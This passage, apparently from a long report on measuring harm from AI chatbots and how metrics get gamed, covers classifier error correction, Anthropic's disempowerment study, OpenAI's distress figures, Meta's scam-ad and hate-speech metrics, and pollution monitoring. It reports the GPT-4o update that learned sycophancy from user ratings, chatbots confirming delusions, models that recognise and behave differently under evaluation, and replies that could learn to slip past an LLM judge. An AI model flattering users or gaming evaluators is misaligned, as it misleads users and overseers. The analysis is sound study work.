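A correction applies to one detector, one model and one group of users, and each method assumes that some quantity stays constant. Suppose the true prevalence in the example doubles to 0.2% but the detector's sensitivity and specificity don't change. The flag rate rises from 0.59% to 0.68%. An analyst who still uses the old shares of harmful conversations, 15% of flagged ones and 0.01% of unflagged ones, would report a rise from 0.10% to 0.11%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would give the correct 0.20%, because it relies only on sensitivity and specificity. An old prediction-powered correction would give 0.19%.

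A new version of the chatbot can also change the detector's error rates. If a more effusive writing style lowers specificity from 99.5% to 99.4%, a Rogan-Gladen correction that uses the old error rates will give 0.21%, and harm will seem to have doubled after the launch even though it has not changed.

Fiedler found much larger shifts between real models. The test compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma, barely above the 1.00 expected from random guessing, and to 1.38 for Qwen. In the raw scores, Gemma was 12.7 points behind Qwen. Applying one shared correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using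 separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to about 15 points.

A service's users also change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users are becoming more global and diverse and are using it for a broader range of tasks. A detector that reviewers checked mainly on English conversations may make different mistakes in other languages. A company would therefore need new human labels after each major release and at intervals in between. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and stating whether several models share one correction.

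### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

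A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they do next. The study therefore mainly measures disempowerment potential, which means whether a conversation could disempower the person. It rates three types of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information |
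| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgements to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

In one example of severe reality distortion from the classifier's instructions, a user wants to invest their life savings based on the idea that moon phases predict the price of Bitcoin, and the AI praises the method. Role-play and coding errors do not count as reality distortion.

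To protect privacy, the researchers used software to analyse the conversations instead of reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233, or 7.35% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on the three types of potential and on four risk factors, including vulnerability and emotional attachment. It then checked the moderate and severe cases for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Software then grouped similar cases and summarised each group so the researchers could study patterns.

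Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer at the severe level, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe user vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

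The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. So the overall rate could fall just because more programmers started using Claude.

### From potential harm to actual harm

Opus flagged 0.048% of conversations for signs of actual reality distortion and 0.018% for signs of actual action distortion. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude endorsed their theories. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements, though they point out that people may regret a judgement only years later, or never notice that it was not their own.

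Opus checked moderate cases as well as severe ones, so many of the actual distortions may have come from conversations with only moderate potential. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 therefore doesn't show that 63% of the severe cases led to a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues describe the rates of actual distortion as a likely lower bound, since many people would never return to tell Claude what happened. This accounts for missed cases but not for false alarms, which raise the measured rate. If the process wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Opus also had to decide from a single transcript whether a belief was false, and a user who thinks a colleague is spying on her, for example, may be right.

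### How well the Claude classifier agreed with a person

One human labeller rated 50 English conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with those from Opus. The ratings matched exactly in 74.3% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.3%. Agreement within one level is a generous standard, because a one-level difference between moderate and severe can change the headline rate.

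The researchers included many conversations that an early version of the classifier had rated severe, because otherwise they would have had almost no serious cases to compare. But a sample of 50 conversations is too small to show much about false alarms in ordinary traffic. Even if all 50 had been harmless and Opus had flagged none, its false-positive rate could still have been nearly 6%, more than 70 times the reported 0.076%. The check on the classifiers of actual distortion was weaker still. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the output matched their own judgement on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they searched for those examples.

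The scale for users who treat Claude as an authority wrongly flagged conversations in which the roles were reversed and users made Claude call them "Master". These were the second most common kind of case in that category.

The error bars, such as the 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for actual reality distortion, reflect only chance variation in which conversations were sampled, not classifier mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as high-precision estimates.

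The first filter is a smaller problem. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku removed 11.7% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one type of potential. If it removed the same share of severe reality distortion cases, the corrected rate would be 0.086% instead of 0.076%.

Privacy makes better human labels hard to get. Both checks used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers viewed no user data without permission. Haiku kept 21.6% of these conversations as relevant, compared with 7.35% of ordinary traffic, so the classifier's error rates may also differ between the two groups. Labeling a random sample of ordinary traffic would require people to read private conversations. Anthropic could ask a random sample of users for consent, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

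### An apparent rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in more than 500,000 rated conversations from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual distortion also increased in the summer but declined towards the end of the year.

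The same classifiers scored every month, so a change of instrument cannot explain the rise. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of it, because rates also rose within those topics. But the users who rate conversations may have changed. Suppose that 1,000 people a month rate a risky conversation and another 49,000 rate something else, often to complain that Claude made a mistake. If a better model cuts those other ratings to 24,000, the share of risky conversations doubles from 2% to 4%, even though their number stays the same. Sharma and colleagues consider such a change plausible. Users also tended to rate risky conversations favourably, so a drop in complaints about mistakes would remove few of them from the rated conversations.

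Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, which would give the classifiers more to detect. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued for months instead of jumping at the launch. Newer models might also write in a way that the classifiers judge differently, as the judge in Fiedler's biology test did with Gemma. Human labels for random samples from early and late in the year could test this last explanation, but they could not show whether different people had started giving feedback.

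### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gives rates for three signs of distress or dependence. OpenAI published them on 27 October 2025, when it announced a model update that more than 170 clinicians had helped with.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
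| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% was 560,000 people. Each 0.15% figure was about 1.2 million people, and some people were in more than one group. In Arise News' *OpenAI Reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT Users Show Signs of Psychosis*, Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, called 0.07% "actually quite significant" at the scale of a population.

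The first two rates describe the user's condition, not ChatGPT's behaviour. Distress exists in every society, as OpenAI notes, so any service with 800 million users will have some who are distressed. The rates could mean that ChatGPT makes some people ill, that ill people seek it out, or that people tell it things they tell nobody else. The Claude study's rate for reality distortion does describe the chatbot's behaviour.

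The Claude study counts conversations, while OpenAI's most quoted figures count people over a week, which gives a detector more chances to misclassify each person. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, a detector that wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless messages would count about 0.1% of healthy users who send 100 messages a week.

OpenAI acknowledges the base-rate problem. It compares its detection to testing for a rare disease, accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. But the announcement gives no sensitivity, specificity or confidence interval, and it does not state whether 0.07% is a raw flag rate or a corrected estimate, so outsiders cannot apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the figure is a raw flag rate, a detector with 99.93% specificity could have produced it even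 if there were no true cases.

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated whether more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies were desirable, and their agreement with one another was between 71% and 77%. This agreement does not validate the rates either, because they were judging the replies, not whether users were ill. Some of the agreement would also have arisen by chance.

Their ratings are relevant to a different claim in the announcement, that the updated model gives far fewer bad replies. The size of the improvement depends on who or what did the scoring:

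| Topic | Fall in bad replies, live traffic | Fall in bad replies, automated test | Fall in bad replies, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

Part of the difference arises because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the baseline in the other columns is an earlier version of GPT-5. The choice of test cases probably matters too. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and the error rates do not represent average traffic. A test made from an old model's failures favours the new model, since some of those failures happened by chance and the old model would have avoided them on a second attempt.

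OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It gives no new rates for psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance. If the 0.07% rate from October 2025 still held, it would represent about 630,000 people a week. But the model and its users have changed since then, and OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with the first.

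OpenAI has since released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). The article also covers a report that these safeguards did not send parents the alerts they were supposed to. Either the detector or a later step could have caused the missing alerts. If the detector misses suicidal teenagers, the published rate would also be too low.

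### What happened afterwards, and who can check

Neither company's figures cover what happens to people after the flagged conversation. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user came back a week later in a worse state. A person who stops using a chatbot may have recovered, gone to hospital or died, and a weekly rate falls by the same amount in each case. The researchers recommend interviewing users and analysing their conversations across several sessions. Interviewing both flagged and unflagged users would show whether a flag predicts anything about their lives.

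Each set of figures also covers only one service. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary considerably between providers, because models behave differently and attract different people. If ChatGPT became less warm towards emotionally attached users, some of them might move to another chatbot. ChatGPT's rate would improve, but those people could be just as dependent as before. Adding up the companies' figures would not solve this, because the definitions differ and someone who uses two services would be counted twice. The Claude researchers have published their prompts so that other companies can use the same definitions.

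Outsiders have few ways to check the rates that companies report. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that researchers can study public social media posts from outside, while only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. An outside auditor has to persuade users to donate their data, and people who donate may not be typical. Companies choose how to define and measure harm. Belli, who co-founded an ethics team at Twitter, also warns that companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time. In 2024, for example, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram.

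Authorities can demand records from companies. The Associated Press article *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety. A subpoena may reveal how the company produced its figures, but it does not provide regular measurements.

Human review is also scarce inside the companies. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with disturbing messages on ChatGPT. Independently checking a published rate would take fewer readers. In the earlier example, 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged conversations were enough to estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within about 0.02 percentage points, if the reviewers judged them correctly. The auditor would have to choose the conversations, because a company could leave out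 the worst ones, and would need permission to read 11,000 private conversations, many of them from people in distress.

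## Cases in which the number improved and the harm did not

A company that knows which cases an auditor will see can improve its number by fixing only those. Meta did this with scam advertisements in Japan. A number can also improve when a company reports a ratio that leaves out the harm it failed to find. The same can happen when a company trains a chatbot on a signal, such as user ratings, that usually accompanies good replies but also rewards some bad ones.

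### Selecting what the meter sees: scam ads in Japan

In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about a flood of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters described what followed in a December 2025 report based on internal Meta documents.

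Anyone can search Meta's ads by keyword in its public Ad Library. Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

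Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent member of the ruling party told a local outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not make verification mandatory. The ministry declined to comment, so it is unclear how much the cleaner search results contributed to that outcome.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the deletions were not misleading because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. In his view, fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year.

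The deletions protected people who would otherwise have seen those ads. But search results are a good guide to the whole platform only if the company treats the ads that appear in searches the same way as all the others. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and 1,000 of them contain a word that regulators search for. Deleting those 1,000 would reduce the scams in the search results by 100% and the scams on the platform by 10%. Reuters gives no figure for the scam ads that the searches missed, so the actual gap between the two reductions in Japan is unknown.

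The fall in user reports is better evidence because it does not depend on the regulators' keywords. But people cannot report a scam they do not recognise, and they report fewer when reporting is difficult. In December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticised Meta for not giving users adequate tools to report scam ads.

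Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff built keyword lists for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". They also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default. This makes past failures harder to see, though the change is defensible because a blocked ad cannot hurt anyone. Meta's software also began rechecking ads for violations whenever they appeared in a search. Ads that nobody searched for were not rechecked, so a regulator's search results would tend to be cleaner than the rest of the platform.

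Repeating some searches and deleting the results is far cheaper for Meta than verifying all advertisers. Meta estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion and could also reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion based on its 2024 total. The two-effort model predicts the most wasteful gaming in this situation.

A regulator could avoid the problem by having its own staff examine a random sample of the ads that people saw. It could also use police and bank records, which nobody can improve by deleting search results. Singapore's police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of social media fraud victims there had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. Both figures are shares,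 though, so they could stay the same while total fraud rose or fell.

AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Issues in Science and Technology cites direct evidence that leading models can tell when they are being evaluated.

### Taiwan's scanner, and ads that moved abroad

Taiwan relied less on Meta's cooperation. In 2023 it passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, then extended the requirement to all advertisers when Meta's response disappointed regulators. Meta's staff wrote that the company would face a $180,000 fine for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines for ignoring the rules would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

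Taiwan's government developed its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and set up a portal where citizens could report fraud. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter rules had cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96% over the past year and the rate of ads impersonating someone by 94%.

The effect was smaller in Meta's own tests, where verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. The two results could both be correct, because the ministry's figures cover particular kinds of scam over a longer period and include the effects of fines and scanning. But the ministry also has a reason to favour numbers that make its law look successful, and scammers can learn to evade a government scanner just as they evade Meta's filters.

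Even an accurate count for Taiwan would overstate the worldwide benefit. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often elsewhere. According to an internal document from March 2025, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the same would apply to the harm. If an advertiser had paid for a million views across five countries, for example, the other four might have received the full million. Taiwan's count for that advertiser would fall to zero while the total stayed the same.

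Meta's staff concluded that verifying advertisers in one country would move scams to other countries unless the company enforced verification globally. The company considered announcing universal verification in 2025, postponed the announcement, and then cancelled it. Chatbot rules could also move harm abroad. If a company had to meet a limit on manipulative replies only in France, it could give French users a different model and leave everyone else with the old one.

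The dispute in Taiwan continued in August 2026, when the government fined Meta NT$5 million in each of two cases. One concerned disclosing that an ad used AI-generated or deepfake images of a person, and the other concerned Meta's duty to deal with scam ads. A month later, opposition legislators argued that such penalties were too weak. According to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, they put the average fine at NT$31,000 per case (roughly $1,000), cited a government dashboard showing NT$164.3 billion in fraud losses over two years, and said that nine-tenths of scam ads came from Meta's platforms.

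These losses are closer to the harm that matters than any count of ads. But a two-year total does not show whether losses rose or fell after the new rules, and it may include frauds that began with a phone call instead of an ad. Monthly losses from frauds that started with an ad would be a better check on the ministry's 96%.

### Choosing a flattering ratio: hate speech on Facebook

For years, Facebook published a "proactive rate" for hate speech:

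proactive rate = posts that Facebook found before any user reported them / all posts that Facebook acted on

The rate rose from about 24% in late 2017 to more than 97% in 2021. The formula leaves out posts that neither Facebook nor its users caught, so the rate does not show that Facebook caught 97% of hate speech.

Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts. Facebook's software finds and removes 4,850 of them, and moderators remove another 150 after users complain. The proactive rate is 4,850/5,000, or 97%, while 95% of the hateful posts stay up. If moderators ignored half of the valid complaints, the rate would rise to 98.5%, even though more hate speech would remain.

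The example is close to Facebook's own estimate. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in which staff estimated that the company might act on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. The proactive rate was probably an accurate measure of who found a post first. It could also help show whether Facebook was relying less on victims to report abuse, but not how much abuse people saw.

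Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, replied in October 2021 that prevalence was the better measure. Facebook estimated it by having reviewers label a sample of the content people viewed. By this measure, hate speech made up about five in every 10,000 views, down by almost half over the previous three quarters. Rosen also argued that focusing on removals was wrong, because Facebook showed suspect posts to fewer people when it was not certain enough to remove them.

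This defence was good in principle. Prevalence counts hateful posts that the software missed, as long as reviewers recognise them, and it gives more weight to posts that more people see. The defence is also compatible with the internal estimate, since a company can remove few hateful posts and still hide many of the others.

But prevalence is also a ratio, so it would halve if people viewed twice as many posts in total and the same number of hateful ones. An average over all users hides concentrated abuse, because five views in 10,000 could mean a little hate speech for everyone or a great deal for a small minority. Facebook wrote the definition, drew the sample and employed or contracted the reviewers, so outsiders still had to trust the company.

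Meta now uses similar figures to defend its handling of scam ads. After the two fines in Taiwan, it said it had dealt with more than 99% of reported links within the required 24 hours, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. That figure is relevant to whether Meta met the deadline, but it doesn't cover scams that nobody reported. It might well rise if reporting became so difficult that people reported only the most obvious scams.

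Removal totals don't measure the share of scam ads that a platform catches. *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026) reports that Meta took down more than 3.1 million scam ads in Taiwan between January and July 2026. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), when the European Commission announced its preliminary finding in December, Meta rejected it and said it had removed 159 million ads in the last year, as well as 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. If scammers post twice as many ads and Meta keeps catching the same share, its removals double, and so does the number of scam ads that reach people.

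The European Commission emphasised exposure instead, finding that millions of deceptive ads had produced billions of views in the EU. The finding, which Meta can still contest, could lead to a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. The two sides' numbers are compatible, because Meta could have removed 159 million ads and still shown people millions of others.

Meta's threshold for banning advertisers helps explain how the number can improve while the harm does not. Horwitz and Tham, reporting for Reuters, found that Meta bans an advertiser only if its software puts the probability of fraud at 95% or more. It charges suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. If the software's probabilities are accurate, about 900 of every 1,000 advertisers rated at 90% would be fraudulent, and none would reach the threshold for a ban. A high threshold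 protects honest businesses from wrongful bans, but it also means that Meta can remove many advertisers and still leave a lot of fraud. Some people probably see far more scam ads than others, because Meta's personalisation system tends to show more of them to users who click on them.

The choice of denominator also matters for the target Meta set in March 2026, which is for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). The company expects the other 10% to come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. But that 10% is about $20 billion a year, and Reuters reported that the scam ads Meta considers high-risk bring in up to $7 billion. Meta could meet the target without losing any of that money. A target for the share of scam ads that come from unverified advertisers would be harder to meet by verifying a few large, honest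 companies, although Stone is right that verification alone does not stop every scam.

### Optimising a correlated signal: flattery in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. No one at OpenAI seems to have intended this. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

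OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

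A small change in the mixture can be enough to reverse what the model learns. Suppose that a flattering reply loses one point on the main signal and gains three points on user ratings, and that ratings have weight w in the total. The net reward for flattery is

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

Flattery lowers the model's score by 0.2 points when the weight is 20%, but raises it by 0.2 points when the weight is 30%, in which case training makes the model more flattering. The ratings could still be a good guide to most other qualities of a reply, such as whether it answered the question.

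Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on its standard datasets, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy specifically.

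The company chose the numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test measured users' preferences between replies, how much they used the model, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It was a weak check on the new reward signal because the signal used the same ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval should do well on the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

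In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that becomes tiresome after a week, but maybe not with emotional dependence, because a dependent user can stay satisfied for years.

OpenAI gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how many of its 500 million weekly users were harmed. Its explanation of the cause was an early assessment, and several changes happened at once, so the episode is weak evidence about how much ratings alone contributed to the sycophancy. It is still strong evidence that good ratings can accompany worse behaviour.

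### Approval for conversations that may mislead people

In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues used to study trends during 2025, Claude's users also tended to favour those that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these three types of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The patterns were consistent across topics, so the difference is unlikely to arise only because, for example, programmers give more negative ratings than people who ask for relationship advice.

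Users' ratings depended on whether they noticed the problem. Conversations with signs that a user had adopted a false belief had above-average approval, perhaps because someone who believes a false theory is pleased to have it confirmed. Approval was well below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had been distorted. The classifiers often identified those cases by expressions of regret, so low approval is to be expected.

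If a company used thumbs-down ratings as a harm metric, it would miss many of the people with false beliefs and could conclude that these conversations were among its best. But the study cannot prove that the risky replies caused the approval, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Some people may also want to hand over decisions, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

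The researchers also tested whether a trained reward model favours disempowering replies. They created 360 prompts designed to elicit unhelpful deference or validation, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected replies with a reward model trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for high reward scores did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. This is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but the reward model did not correct the problem, even though less disempowering replies were often available. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversations.

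A company could specifically penalize disempowering replies. In the same experiment, a selector that always avoided replies an LLM judge labelled disempowering could reduce their rate, but the same judge also measured the result. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that a model trained this way would learn to write disempowering replies that the judge misses.

### How common is such gaming?

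Case reports cannot show how often a metric improves while the harm does not, because the cases that become public are not typical. Reuters obtained internal documents about the Ad Library, and a former employee disclosed Facebook's estimate for hate speech. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was obvious enough that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. If a company games a metric and no documents leak, or a chatbot becomes slightly worse and nobody notices, the case would not appear in a collection like this.

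A list of scandals could also make metrics seem worse than they are, because journalists have little reason to write about a metric that improved as the harm fell. Leaked documents may give an incomplete picture of even one company. According to Horwitz and Tham, Meta's spokesman said that the documents Reuters saw "present a selective view" of the company's approach.

To estimate how often companies game metrics, researchers would have to choose a set of metrics before knowing how they turned out. They would then have to compare each metric with an independent measure of the same harm, before and after companies had a reason to improve the metric.

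## What happened when instruments replaced self-reports of pollution

China and India changed who took air pollution readings and who could alter them, and economists checked the official numbers against satellite data or repeat measurements. The changes greatly reduced false reporting, at least at first, but people who could no longer record a false number sometimes found another way to get a low one.

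### The day the stations went automatic

In the early 2010s, environmental bureaus in Chinese cities collected pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. City leaders' promotions depended partly on these readings. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. Many people doubted the figures because the US Embassy in Beijing had been publishing its own hourly readings since 2008, which were typically higher.

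The government then connected the stations to a national network that published readings in real time. One group of cities had to join by January 2013 and another by January 2014. Software raised an alert if readings from nearby stations conflicted. Stations needed new equipment for some pollutants but kept the same equipment and method for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the changeover to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding. Their method, a regression discontinuity design, relies on the fact that the air has no reason to get suddenly dirtier on the day a station joins a network. They fitted one trend to the readings before the switch and another to the readings after it, and measured the gap between the two on the day itself. In simplified form,

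PM10 = βA + f(t) + A × g(t) + station, season and weather effects

Here t is the number of days since the switch, and A is 0 before it and 1 after it. The function f describes the trend before the switch, g lets the trend change afterwards, and β is the sudden jump at the switch. The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities, with one such design for each station, although all the stations in a city switched on the same day.

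After automation, reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which was 35% of the new average and about 40% of the average that cities had reported before. The increase lasted. In a separate comparison, cities that had switched had readings 24% to 32% higher over the following year than cities that had not.

The air did not get worse. Satellites that measure how much sunlight airborne particles block recorded no jump, and neither did the monitors at US consulates in five cities. Greenstone and colleagues found an even larger jump, of 57 micrograms, in cities that waited for the government's deadline, which suggests that the jump did not come from cities choosing a convenient date for the switch. They also found that a new rule requiring more hours of data per day could not have produced the jump by itself.

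The pattern across pollutants also points to deliberate under-reporting. PM10 determined a city's official air pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from hiding other pollutants. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Under-reporting of PM10 was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant increase in reported PM10.

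Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, independently reproduced the results. The findings held when they rebuilt the weather data with more stations and changed the statistical controls. They found a jump in the satellite measure in one subset of the data, but it was too small to matter, and they found none in the full sample.

The same instruments measured PM10 before and after the switch, so the 35% is an estimate of how much officials had altered the readings before they reached Beijing. Automation made it much harder to change a reading after the instrument had produced it. An AI regulator that received a company's classifier flags directly, instead of in a quarterly summary, would gain similar protection against edited reports, but direct reporting would not change what the classifier counts.

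### Accurate readings of unusual moments

A factory that cannot edit its readings may still be able to choose what the instrument measures. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) studied plants whose chimneys already had continuous monitors that uploaded readings every hour. In July 2014, China cut the limit for sulphur dioxide from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. The researchers compared the monitor readings with NASA satellite measurements around 35 relatively isolated plants.

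| Regions | New limit (mg/m³) | Change at the chimney monitors | Change seen by the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Most polluted and populous | 50 | −51% | None |

These figures are in log points, which exaggerate large falls, so the 51% is actually a drop of about 40%. The satellite also detects sulphur dioxide from neighbouring sources, which may explain why, in the less polluted regions, it recorded a smaller fall than the monitors did. When Karplus and colleagues included only the most isolated plants in those regions, the two measures fell by almost the same amount, 26.8% and 27.0%.

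In the regions with the strictest limit, satellite data did not support the large improvement shown in the monitor data. The penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Some plants in these regions also stopped reporting for a few weeks, saying that their pollution controls were not working properly, and had much better readings when they resumed. Plants may have falsified their data, or they may have shifted production to boilers without monitors, in which case every reading could have been correct.

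The comparison covers few plants, and the 51% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 98 log points. Not every plant in the strict regions pretended to comply. Just after the deadline, the monitors showed plants there exceeding the limit about half the time.

In the United States, local areas apparently lowered their pollution readings by polluting less on the days when monitors ran. Many official monitors for airborne particles run only one day in six to save money, and the EPA publishes the schedule a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used daily satellite data to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

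Particle pollution was on average 1.6% higher on the unmonitored days, a small gap about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap at the one-day-in-six sites disappeared after their monitors closed.

Some of the coordination may have come from local governments, which risk federal penalties if their county fails the standard. They were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings. Local governments can also turn the instrument off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days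 with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of monitors with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

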